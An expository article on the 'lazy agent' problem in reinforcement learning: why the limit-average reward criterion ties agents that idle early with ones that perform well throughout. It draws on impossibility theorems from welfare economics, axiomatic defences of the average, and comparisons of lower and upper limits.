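# The "lazy agent" problem: why the long-run average reward ignores when an agent performs well

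## Agents, rewards and the long-run average

The "lazy agent" problem arises in scoring an agent that acts forever. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn to act well from rewards, such an agent is often scored by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. Two agents can have the same score even if one works well from the first step and the other does nothing useful for a million steps before it starts working well. One objection to this score is that it favours laziness. Researchers in the field also use "lazy" for a different fault, that of an agent that keeps putting off a reward it could collect.

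### Steps, policies and reward records

An agent is a system that acts, and its environment is whatever responds to the actions. The two interact in steps, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls "cycles". In each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the step went. The environment may be deterministic, so that the same actions always bring the same responses, or it may be partly random.

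A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts after each possible history, which is the full list of earlier actions, observations and rewards. In a deterministic environment, a policy without randomness produces exactly one endless sequence of rewards, r₁, r₂, r₃, …, called its reward record. Comparing two such policies means ranking their reward records, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

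*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If rewards have some other lower and upper bound, subtracting the lowest possible reward from each and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest puts them in this range without changing the ranking of the averages. For example, on a scale from −20 to 80, a reward of 30 becomes 0.5.

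Much of the theory assumes a simple kind of environment, the Markov decision process. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) uses a version with finitely many states, in which the agent knows its current state. The chances of each next state and each reward depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A policy can then be as simple as a table with one action for each state.

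A machine can be fresh, worn or broken, and in each step an agent can run it or service it. Running a fresh or worn machine earns 1, but a fresh machine becomes worn and a worn one breaks. Running a broken machine earns 0 and leaves it broken. Servicing earns 0 and always makes the machine fresh. An agent that starts with a fresh machine and services it only when it breaks has the reward record 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and so on. An agent that services it as soon as it is worn has the record 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The first policy is plainly better, and any sensible score should rank it higher.

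Hutter and Majeed both want a theory for environments where the whole history can matter. The reason Hutter gives in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) is that the real world is not completely observable and some events, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

### Why adding up the rewards fails

The obvious score is the total reward, which works well for the machine at any fixed date. After 600 steps, the agent that waits for a breakdown has earned 400 and the other agent 300; after 6,000 steps, the totals are 4,000 and 3,000. But if the agents never stop, both totals grow without bound. So does the total of a third agent that earns only 1 every thousand steps. All three totals are infinite, so, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, they cannot be used to compare the agents.

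The total reward stays finite in some tasks. Majeed mentions those in which every policy eventually reaches a final state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no reward. A single game of chess with a move limit is one example. When a task has no natural end, the total usually does not distinguish good policies from mediocre ones.

One could pick a lifetime of m steps and add up the rewards until then. Hutter has no objection to this if the lifetime really is m. Dividing the total by m doesn't change how policies rank, since it shrinks every policy's total by the same factor. But people seldom know the lifetime. How long they are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs.

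A wrong guess about an agent's lifetime can matter a lot. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, offer an agent three paths. Their values fit a first path that gives a reward of 2 per step from the third step on, a second that gives 10 from the sixth, and a third that gives 11 from the seventh. An agent with a lifetime of 5 steps should take the first path, which yields 6 while the others yield nothing. For lifetimes of 6 to 15 steps, the second path is best. At 16 steps the second and third tie at 110, and for every longer lifetime the third is best. (Kaelbling and colleagues name the second path as the best for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. That looks like a slip, since with these rewards the second path yields 9,950 and the third 10,934.) The best choice therefore depends on the exact lifetime when it is short but stops changing once it is long enough, which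 is much of the appeal of letting the lifetime m grow without bound.

### The running average and its limit

The running average at step m is the sum of the rewards up to that step, divided by m:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

For the agent that services its machine only after a breakdown, the first six steps look like this.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
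| Total so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Running average | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The running average is exactly 2/3 at every third step. Between these steps it is higher, but after m steps the excess is at most 2/(3m), which shrinks to zero as m grows. The value it approaches, 2/3, is the limit average. The same reasoning gives a limit average of 1/2 for the agent that services its machine early and 0.001 for the agent that earns 1 once in a thousand steps. The limit averages therefore rank the three agents correctly, which their infinite totals could not do.

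When outcomes depend on chance, the definition uses the expected value of the running average, which is its mean over all possible outcomes. Researchers who study Markov decision processes call the result the "gain". Dewanto and Gallagher trace it to Howard, who examined it in 1960 as a way to avoid infinite total rewards.

If rewards are between 0 and 1, the running average also stays between 0 and 1, but it may not converge. Suppose an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of every block of zeros, the running average is 1/3 (1 out of 3, 5 out of 15, 21 out of 63). At the end of the later blocks of ones, it is 5/7, then 21/31, and it tends to 2/3. The average keeps swinging between these two levels because each new block is long enough to reverse the previous change. Hutter gives this sequence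 as an example where the limit average does not exist.

Majeed avoids this difficulty by using the lower level, 1/3 in this case. This is called the limit inferior, the lowest level that the running average keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. It equals the ordinary limit whenever that limit exists. Majeed calls this a "cheap trick" and leaves open whether it ranks policies meaningfully. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the limit average always exists for policies that depend only on the current state, so the problem does not arise for them. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) states a further assumption, common in work on learning, under which a policy's average is also the same from every starting state.

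### What speaks for the limit average

The limit average has no parameters, so nobody has to choose a lifetime or a discount rate. Hutter calls the passage to the limit a "natural (non-arbitrary)" choice because it avoids choosing a lifetime. Discounting, the main rival, gives later rewards smaller and smaller weights so that even an infinite sum is finite, but someone must decide how fast the weights fall. In the example with three paths, the second path scores highest with a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before), and the first scores highest with a factor of 0.2. The limit averages are 2, 10 and 11, so the third path is best by that measure.

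*Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, intended as a single definition. If the measure depended on a freely chosen discount rate, each rate would give a different definition. The choice also causes practical problems. When Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard learning method, with various discount factors, high factors slowed learning and low factors led to worse policies.

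Researchers still work on the limit average, mostly for tasks with no natural end. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends it for tasks in which a good policy repeatedly visits the same states, as the machine does. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) gives long-term performance as the reason to use it. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that discounting puts more weight on early costs, so starting conditions matter, while the average weights all times equally and depends on how the system behaves once it has settled. This property is useful for a plant that is meant to run for years, but it is also the reason the agent is called lazy.

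### Two complaints about laziness

Section 2.5.2.1 of Majeed's thesis reviews undiscounted ways to score an agent, ending with the limit average. Majeed notes as a "side effect" that agents tend to be lazy under it. Limit optimality does not distinguish an agent that gets "high rewards at the end" from one that has "the average performance from the start", which, Majeed writes, "unfairly rewards the 'lazy' behavior". Majeed counts this among the reasons people prefer discounting, but gives no example and does not explain why it is unfair. Since an endless record has no end, "at the end" presumably means from some late step onwards.

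The observation behind the "lazy agent" complaint predates the complaint. Kaelbling and colleagues wrote in 1996 that the long-run average gives no way to distinguish a policy that earns a lot of reward in its initial phase from one that does not. They called this a problem with the criterion but did not mention laziness or fairness. Hutter made the same point in 2003, noting that changing finitely many rewards does not affect an infinite average.

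Hutter's next paragraph in that article, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", describes a different problem. The agent there can earn a holiday by working first, and longer work earns a disproportionately longer holiday. An agent with no last day always gains by postponing the holiday, so it works without a break and never takes the holiday. The example goes back to Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which does not use the slogan. Hutter used the slogan again in 2006, for an agent that can claim a single reward and gets slightly more for each step it waits.

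Majeed may have taken the word "lazy" from Hutter, who supervised his thesis, but their complaints are different. Majeed objects that a good record and a worse one get the same score. Hutter's agent ends up with a record of all zeros, which is bad by any scoring method, and the puzzle is how an agent that wants more reward could end up there.

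## An agent that idles first and works well afterwards

Agent A earns 0.8 at every step. Agent B earns nothing for a million steps and 0.8 at every step after that. B does not use the idle steps to learn, prepare or save anything up. Yet both agents have a limit average of 0.8, so by that score they are equally good.

Once the idle start is over, B's total reward after m steps is 0.8 × (m − 1,000,000), and its running average is 0.8 − 800,000/m.

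| Steps | A's total | B's total | A's lead | B's running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 8 million | 7.2 million | 800,000 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 800 million | 799.2 million | 800,000 | 0.7992 |

B never makes up any of the lost reward. Its average approaches 0.8 only because the same loss of 800,000 is spread over more and more steps.

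### Why the opening drops out

The general proof takes a few lines and comes from a lemma in Hutter's 2006 article. Write U(1,m) for the running average at step m, and U(k,m) for the average of the rewards from step k to step m. The first m rewards consist of the k − 1 opening rewards and the rest, so

m · U(1,m) = (k − 1) · U(1,k−1) + (m − k + 1) · U(k,m)

Rearranging gives

U(k,m) − U(1,m) = (k − 1)/(m − k + 1) · [U(1,m) − U(1,k−1)]

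All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the square bracket lies between −1 and 1. As m grows with k fixed, the fraction in front of the bracket shrinks to zero, and so does the difference between the averages with and without the opening. If one average has a limit, the other has the same limit. For B, k is 1,000,001 and the average without the opening is exactly 0.8. At 10 million steps, the fraction is 1/9 and the bracket is 0.72, so the difference is 0.08 and the average with the opening is 0.72.

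The proof holds whatever happens in the opening and however long it lasts, as long as it ends. Hutter calls this an "obvious fact (and problem)". For records whose average has no limit, Majeed uses the limit inferior, the lowest level the average keeps returning to. It also ignores the opening, because two averages have the same limit inferior if the gap between them shrinks to zero.

The lemma also applies when the discarded opening grows with the run. If the running average converges, the average over the latest tenth of the run converges to the same value, so an evaluator could always discard the first nine tenths of the record and still end up with the same score. This stops working when the remaining part becomes too small a share of the run. For example, the running average of the record 1, 0, 1, 0, … converges to 1/2, but the latest reward alone keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

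### Idling at rare steps

An agent can also spread its idling over the whole run. Suppose it earns 0 at idle steps and 0.8 at all others, and N(m) of the first m steps are idle. Its running average is then 0.8 − 0.8 × N(m)/m. If the share of idle steps, N(m)/m, tends to zero, the loss does too, even if the agent idles at infinitely many steps.

Agent C idles at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The first million steps contain a thousand squares, so C's running average is then 0.7992. By step one trillion, C has idled a million times and lost 800,000 in reward, as much as B. Its loss grows without bound, but its limit average is still 0.8.

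Agent D idles at every tenth step, so its share of idle steps stays at 1/10. Its limit average is therefore 0.72, which ranks it below both B and C. But D's total is ahead of B's until step 10 million, when both have earned 7.2 million. Someone who stops the agents after 5 million steps gets 3.6 million from D and 3.2 million from B.

*A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker, 2024) gives conditions under which a ranking must follow the limit average, and its treatment of repeating records explains why idling lowers D's score. If a record repeats one block of rewards forever, its limit average is the average of the block. Raising any reward in the block raises the score because the improvement recurs with every repetition. The records of A and D both repeat every ten steps. B's and C's records do not repeat, and the steps on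 which they fall short of A make up an ever smaller share of the run.

Idling at a vanishing share of steps cannot change the long-run average when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it can when rewards are unbounded. Suppose an environment offers a reward of n at step n² and nothing at other steps. An agent that collects every reward has earned n(n + 1)/2 after n² steps, so its running average tends to 1/2. An agent that idles at the square-numbered steps has an average of 0, even though those steps make up a vanishing share of the total.

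### The objection from dominance

A earns at least as much as B at every step and more at a million of them, so A's record dominates B's. The strongest argument that the limit average is unfair needs only this fact and the principle that a fair score ranks one agent above another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Economists call this principle strong Pareto and usually apply it to generations of people instead of steps.

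Majeed's own comparison is harder than the one between A and B. Each record in it is ahead at some steps, so one has to decide how to weigh those steps, which isn't necessary for A and B.

The argument also applies to someone who cares as much about the trillionth step as about the first. Suppose B works well at first and takes its million idle steps after step one trillion. A still dominates B, so this person should still put A ahead, but the limit average still ties A and B. The same holds if we shuffle the steps of both records in the same way. Many economists think it wrong to prefer early rewards, and they can consistently object to the tie. Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, quotes Frank Ramsey's 1928 verdict that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible".

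Majeed's phrase "unfairly rewards" is a little too strong, though. If one agent's total reward never falls behind another's, its running average never does either, so the limit average can't rank it lower. Idling therefore doesn't raise B's score, but it doesn't lower it either. This is still a serious problem for someone who uses the score to choose a policy, because a search for the highest limit average may find B as easily as A, or a policy that idles for a trillion steps.

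### Is a finite loss negligible?

One reply is that a loss of 800,000 is negligible in an endless run. Li and Wakker accept this as a consequence of fairness. If infinitely many generations all count the same, they argue, any finite number of them is negligible and "Only the long run matters." The loss is proportionally small in a long run. After a billion steps, B has earned 99.9 per cent as much as A.

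But a small share of a large total can still be a large amount. *Infinite Ethics* makes this point about atrocities. If a hundred thousand other planets had had their own holocausts, the one on Earth might be a tiny fraction of all suffering, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives. The absolute difference an act makes is what matters. The essay limits this answer to finite worlds and calls the infinite case "fundamentally different". The totals of A and B are both infinite, but their difference is finite. Subtracting one record from the other step by step leaves 0.8 at each of a million steps and zero at every other step, which adds up to 800,000.

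The reply also implies that everything anyone will ever observe is negligible, because every observed run is a finite opening stretch of the endless run. Nor does a loss have to be finite to drop out of the limit average, since agent C's loss is infinite and drops out too. Defending the tie between A and C therefore requires the much less obvious claim that a loss doesn't matter if it grows more slowly than the number of steps.

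The reply is right only as a practical point. If the designer knows that any idle start will be short compared with the run, the tie does little harm. But the designer cannot learn this from the limit average, which puts no bound on the length of the start.

### Does it help if the agent can recover?

Another reply is that the limit average is meant for environments where an agent can recover from early mistakes. Majeed notes that researchers usually use it in environments that are "ergodic and/or recoverable", which roughly means that no early action permanently prevents the agent from performing well.

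The word "recover" is ambiguous here. B returns to earning 0.8 per step, which is all the assumption provides, but it does not make up the 800,000 it failed to earn. The reply works only if B makes up that loss.

The assumption makes ties of this kind more common, because idling leaves the limit average unchanged exactly when the agent can recover from it. In the example of the machine that breaks down unless the agent services it, the agent can leave the machine broken for a million steps, then service it and still reach a limit average of 2/3. But if a machine left broken for a hundred steps rusted beyond repair, the same idle start would bring the limit average down to 0.

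A better reason to restrict the limit average to recoverable environments is that one early mistake then does not determine the score forever. This is useful for some purposes, such as evaluating a learner that cannot know at first what works, but such ignorance is not why B idles.

### No single number can do everything

One could keep the limit average and look at the lost 800,000 only when two agents tie. For Markov decision processes, a quantity called bias does this. It would be simpler to have one number that is impartial between steps and also puts A above B. Two demands on such a score seem modest:

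- Swapping the rewards of two steps leaves the score unchanged.
- Raising the reward at any step, without lowering it at another, raises the score.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous score for infinite records meets both demands, where "continuous" means that slight changes in the rewards change the score only slightly. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no real-valued score meets both, even if it is not continuous.

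The proof needs only rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose there were such a score. We list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, and match them in that order to steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let R(p) be the record with a reward of 1 at each step whose fraction is below p and 0 at all other steps. Let R⁺(p) be the same record with a bonus that turns its first 0 into a 1. By the second demand, R⁺(p) scores higher than R(p), so the two scores are the ends of an interval on the number line.

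For any cut-off q higher than p, R(q) has every 1 that R(p) has and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and q. If R(q) has a 1 at the bonus step, it dominates R⁺(p). If it doesn't, we can swap the bonus in R⁺(p) with a 0 at a step where R(q) has an extra 1. The swap doesn't change the score, by the first demand, and R(q) dominates the result. In both cases R(q) scores higher than R⁺(p), so the whole interval for q lies above the interval for p. The table shows the beginning of the records for cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.45, where the swap is necessary.

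| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| R(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R⁺(0.3), with the bonus at step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After swapping steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So every cut-off has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so each cut-off can be matched with a different rational number. But the rational numbers can be arranged in a single endless list, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. There are therefore too few rational numbers for each cut-off to have a different one, so the score cannot exist.

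The limit average stays the same when an early reward is swapped with a late one, but some improvements don't raise it. A discounted sum rises with every improvement but depends on when rewards arrive. A score that respects dominance in every case must either depend on timing or be something other than a single real number.

*On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) shows that the impossibility persists even when the second demand is weakened. The weaker condition is roughly that the score must respond to infinitely many improvements but may ignore finite idle starts like B's. Such a score would at least separate A from C.

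### The case for accepting the tie

Nakamura's condition, uniform Pareto, is much weaker still and leads back to the limit average. It requires ranking one record above another only when the first is better at every step by at least some fixed amount. A does not beat B in this sense, because the two are equal after the first million steps.

Nakamura combines this with four other conditions on a complete ranking:

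- Reordering finitely many steps makes no difference.
- Adding the same amount to both records at one step does not change which ranks higher.
- The ranking is continuous. If records that approach a given record all rank at least as high as some rival, so does the record they approach.
- Suppose one cuts both records off at step T and fills in the rest with their averages so far. If the first then ranks at least as high as the second for every large enough T, it does so in the original comparison too.

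Among records that have a limit average, only the ranking by limit average satisfies all five.

These conditions force the tie between A and B because the conditions on reordering and adding imply that moving reward from one step to another makes no difference. For example, suppose one agent gets rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 at two steps, and another gets 0.4 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 from the second step in both cases leaves 0.2 and 0.4 for the first agent and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second, which are the same rewards in a different order.

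If B gets a raise of 0.01 at every step, it earns 0.01 during the idle start and 0.81 afterwards. Moving 0.005 from each of 159 million later steps to the million opening steps lifts each opening step to 0.805. Every step then earns at least 0.805, which is at least 0.005 more than A earns, so B with the raise ranks above A. The same argument works for any raise, however small, but smaller raises require taking from more later steps. By continuity, B without a raise must rank at least as high as A. Since A also ranks at least as high as B, they tie.

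This is the best defence of the tie, because it shows what one has to give up to avoid it. Continuity seems the weakest of the assumptions. With a raise of 0.01, B's total catches up with A's at 80 million steps, and with a raise of 0.0001, it catches up at 8 billion. With no raise it never catches up, so there is a real break at zero, and it seems odd to require the ranking to be continuous there. Nakamura thinks continuity has normative appeal beyond its technical convenience, and gives up part of the Pareto principle to keep it. Someone persuaded by the dominance argument would keep the Pareto principle and give up continuity.

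Records can also be compared without giving each one a score. Under the catching-up criterion, one record is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its total reward is never lower. A then ranks strictly above B because its lead of 800,000 lasts forever. But the criterion cannot rank two records whose totals keep overtaking each other. It also ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because the first total is always equal or higher, even though the only difference is that each reward comes one step sooner.

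Li and Wakker point to another option, Marcus Pivato's use of nonstandard numbers. These include positive quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number, and A's lead over B could be one of them. Li and Wakker consider this approach conceptually preferable, but they use ordinary numbers, noting that most researchers don't know the nonstandard ones.

### The far future as a dictator

Chichilnisky (1996) makes a broader criticism in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, which is about ranking paths of economic development, with one number for the welfare of each generation. The article calls a way of ranking a "dictatorship of the future" if changing the numbers for any finite number of generations, in both paths, can never change which path ranks higher. Both the limit average and the limit inferior fit this definition.

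The dominance argument concerns only ties, but Chichilnisky's charge also applies when the limit average ranks the idling agent higher. Suppose agent E earns nothing for a trillion steps and 0.8001 per step afterwards. Its limit average is 0.8001, so it ranks above A, even though its total reward stays behind A's for about eight quadrillion steps. A does not dominate E, because E earns more at every step after the first trillion. The charge still applies, because under the limit average any permanent gain per step outweighs any finite loss.

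This is less clearly a fault than in the case of A and B. E eventually gets ahead, and its lead then grows without bound, so someone who counts every step equally has a reason to prefer it. Someone who objects must also assume that the present should sometimes outweigh an endless future. Chichilnisky states this as an axiom and says that the axioms are "by no means unique".

The word "dictatorship" can also mislead, because no single future step can change the limit average. Equal treatment of N generations gives each a weight of 1/N, and as Chichilnisky points out, that weight goes to zero as N grows without bound, for late generations as well as early ones. Only an infinite set of steps can change the limit average, and every such set extends into the far future. Li and Wakker start from the same fact but describe it as fairness.

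The charge is strongest when different people benefit at different steps. If B runs a town's water supply, residents during the first million steps go without and get nothing from the good service that later residents enjoy. If one owner lives through the whole run and receives all the rewards, nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, and the complaint is only that the owner is 800,000 worse off than with A. Chichilnisky also allows for this case, mentioning agents that live forever and evaluate their own futures.

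Discounted sums have the opposite problem. Whenever they rank one record above another, a long enough opening fixes that order whatever rewards come later, which makes them a "dictatorship of the present". Chichilnisky proposes adding a discounted sum to a term for the long run, such as the limit average. Some records have no long-run average, as Chichilnisky (2010) notes in *Sustainable development*, so the second term has to be an extension that covers every record. Among continuous rankings that meet a further condition on trade-offs between generations, only sums of this general form satisfy both axioms. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes another class of rankings that avoids both dictatorships. These rankings count the welfare of the present generation if and only if the future is better off, as it is after B's idle start.

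The sum ranks A above B. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the two parts have equal weight, and the discounted part is scaled so that a constant reward of 0.8 scores 0.8. Then A scores 0.8 and B scores about 0.4, because almost all the discounted weight falls on B's idle start. Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that this ranking must have a drawback, which is that timing now matters. If B's million idle steps began after step one billion instead, B would lose the same 800,000 in reward and A would still rank first, but A's lead would be smaller than 1 divided by a number with four million digits.

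## High rewards late against middling rewards throughout

In the complaint, Majeed compares an agent that gets "high rewards at the end" with one whose performance is average from the start. Suppose a late agent earns 0 on each of the first 50 steps and 1 on each of the next 50, while a steady agent earns 0.5 on all 100. Both earn 50 in total. The steady agent does better in the first half and the late agent in the second, so neither dominates the other. Calling this tie unfair therefore requires a different argument from the one against an agent that merely idles first.

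| Step | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late agent's running average | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Steady agent's running average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At step 50 the steady agent's total is 25 ahead, and the late agent draws level only at the last step.

### Stopping an agent before it pays off

Hutter notes that people often decide how long to run a system by its performance so far. Suppose an evaluator checks each agent at step 50 and switches off any whose running average is below 0.4. The late agent is switched off with no reward, just before it would have started earning 1 at every step. A check at step 75 would also switch it off, after it had earned 25. It passes only if the check comes at step 84 or later.

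This is a good practical reason to prefer the steady agent, but it doesn't show that the steady agent should rank higher when both earn the same. Once the evaluator can switch agents off, they no longer earn the same. If we count the steps after a shutdown at step 50 as zeros, the totals are 50 and 0, and the plain total already ranks the steady agent first. (A run that may end by chance at any step is a different case, and a common ground for discounting.)

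The running average can also mislead the evaluator. At step 75, the late agent has the lower average, but it has earned twice as much as the steady agent over the previous 25 steps. If the run could continue past step 100 and recent rewards predict later ones, the late agent is the better choice.

Hutter considers indifference between early and late rewards a more serious problem than the unknown lifetime, but grants that this indifference "may be acceptable" when the lifetime is finite.

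### Earlier rewards or more even rewards?

Suppose both agents are certain to run for all 100 steps. Someone who still finds the tie unfair may want rewards to come earlier, or may want them to be more even. The late agent does worse than the steady agent on both counts, so comparing the two cannot show which preference the person has. A better comparison is between the steady agent and an early agent, which earns 1 fifty times and then 0 fifty times, because someone who wants earlier rewards would favor the early agent, while someone who wants even rewards would not.

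| Agent | Total reward | Discounted total (factor 0.99) | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 39.5 | 50 |
| Steady | 50 | 31.7 | 70.7 |
| Late | 50 | 23.9 | 50 |

The early agent ranks first under a preference for earlier rewards, such as discounting. If even rewards are preferred, the steady agent ranks first and the other two tie. A preference for even rewards requires a score with diminishing returns, such as the square root of each reward. With the square root, raising a reward from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.71 to the score, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.29.

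Majeed lists the complaint among the reasons for discounting, which suggests a preference for earlier rewards. But that preference is an odd basis for objecting to laziness, because discounting ranks the early agent above the steady agent, which never idles, even though the early agent idles for as many steps as the late agent.

The preference for even rewards has its own problem, because how agents rank depends on the period over which we compare rewards. Someone who objects to long stretches without reward must therefore also say how long is too long. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 has the same sum of square roots as the late agent, although few people would mind a gap of one step. If we add up the rewards in blocks of ten steps before taking square roots, the alternating agent and the steady agent both score 22.4 and the late agent scores 15.8.

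This preference is easy to satisfy without giving up the limit average. If the difference between 0 and 0.5 matters more than the difference between 0.5 and 1, the designer can change the rewards themselves, giving a reward of 0.71 for a performance that used to earn 0.5. The steady agent's average is then higher than the late agent's. This kind of change can't help a designer who wants earlier rewards, because the limit average doesn't depend on when the good steps come as long as equal performance earns equal reward at every step.

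Economists also defend the tie as fair. Nakamura (2025) calls one condition "incremental equity" in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, a revised version of the paper on impartial utilitarianism. This condition implies that moving reward from one step to another makes no difference. Fifty such moves, each shifting 0.5 from a later step to an earlier one, turn the late agent's record into the steady agent's, so the two agents tie.

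Incremental equity follows from Nakamura's conditions on reordering steps and on adding the same amount to both records. Someone who prefers earlier rewards has to reject the reordering condition. The sum of square roots violates the addition condition. For example, it ranks the two-step record (0.5, 0.4) above (1, 0), by 1.34 to 1. Adding 0.6 to both records at the second step gives (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.6), which score 1.71 and 1.77, so the ranking reverses. Someone who accepts both conditions has no reason to object to the late agent, at least over a fixed 100 steps.

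### An endless run has no second half

An endless run has no second half for which the late agent could save its good performance. If it switches from earning 0 per step to earning 1, however late, its limit average is 1, which beats the steady agent's 0.5. If it never switches, its limit average is 0. A single switch produces a tie only if the late agent idles first and then earns 0.5 per step, as the steady agent does.

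To earn more than the steady agent at some steps and still tie with it, the late agent has to keep returning to low rewards. It could repeat its 100-step pattern forever, for a limit average of 1/2, but from step 51 onwards its rewards would be the same as those of an early agent repeating its own pattern. To be late repeatedly, on a larger scale each time, the agent needs longer and longer runs of low rewards.

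In one of Hutter's examples, runs of ones and zeros alternate, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the record begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The table compares this record's running average at the end of several runs with that of Hutter's doubling record, which has no limit average.

| End of run | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.455 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
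| Lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The first record has a limit average of 1/2 because each run makes up a smaller share of the steps so far than the one before. A run of length L ends at step L(L + 1)/2, so it makes up 2/(L + 1) of the record at that point. This share shrinks to zero as L grows, so a single late run barely moves the average. In the doubling record, each run makes up more than half of the steps so far when it ends.

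The first record is probably the closest an endless run can come to Majeed's comparison. Its limit average equals the steady agent's, neither record dominates, and its runs of zeros eventually exceed any given length. The agent also falls further behind in total reward each time, trailing the steady agent by 25 after the run of 100 zeros and by 250 after the run of 1,000, though it overtakes the steady agent during each following run of ones. A general preference for earlier rewards doesn't clearly favour either agent, since every run of zeros falls between two runs of ones. A preference for even rewards still favours the steady agent, because the square roots of its rewards average 0.71, against 0.5 for the other agent.

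The average also keeps swinging if the runs grow by less than doubling. Suppose each run is g times as long as the one before, where g is greater than 1. Each run of zeros is then g times as long as the run of ones before it. At the end of a run of zeros, there are therefore about g zeros for every 1, and the average is close to 1/(1 + g). At the end of a run of ones, it is close to g/(1 + g). With doubling, these levels are 1/3 and 2/3. If the runs grow by only 1 per cent each time, the average keeps moving between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, so the limit still doesn't exist.

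### Lower and upper limits

Such records can arise even in a simple environment. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example with a single state and two actions, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. The running average is then the share of steps at which the agent has chosen the second action, and the agent can make that share oscillate forever.

Majeed's definition values each of these records at the lower limit (limit inferior) of its running average, which is 1/3 for the doubling record. The upper limit (limit superior) is the highest level that the running average keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to, which is 2/3 for the same record. The two limits are equal exactly when the running average converges.

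The steady agent with 0.5 ranks above the agent with doubling runs by the lower limit, but below it by the upper limit. Venel and Ziliotto (2020), in *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs*, describe the lower limit as the view of someone pessimistic about how long the process will last, and the upper limit as the optimist's view. A pessimist expects the process to end after a long drought, when the average is lowest, and so has a reason to choose a steady agent. The lower limit partly answers the complaint about late rewards, but only when droughts keep taking up a substantial share of the process. It still ties the steady agent with the one whose runs have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

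An agent can achieve a high upper limit just by staying in each state for long runs. In an example from Venel and Ziliotto, one state gives a reward of 0 at every step and another gives 1. The agent can stay or switch, but it starts in either state with equal chance and never finds out which one it is in. Whatever it does, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step. Suppose it stays for blocks of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power n² steps in the nth block, and switches after each one. Each block is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the running average comes arbitrarily close to 1 after the good blocks and to 0 after the bad ones, whichever state came first. The agent's upper limit is therefore 1, the highest possible, even though it cannot tell good steps from bad. Its lower limit is 0. An agent that switches at every step gets 1/2 by either measure.

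When chance plays a part, the score also depends on whether one takes the expected value before or after the limit. Majeed's definition takes the lower limit of each possible record first and then the expected value, which gives the blind agent with growing blocks a score of 0. Taking the expected value first gives 1/2 with either the lower or the upper limit, because the expected running average is always 1/2. Taking the upper limit of each record first and then the expected value gives 1. *Beyond discounted returns* explains that the scores from these four definitions always come in this order from lowest to highest, though some may be equal. All four agree for policies that choose each action from the current state alone.

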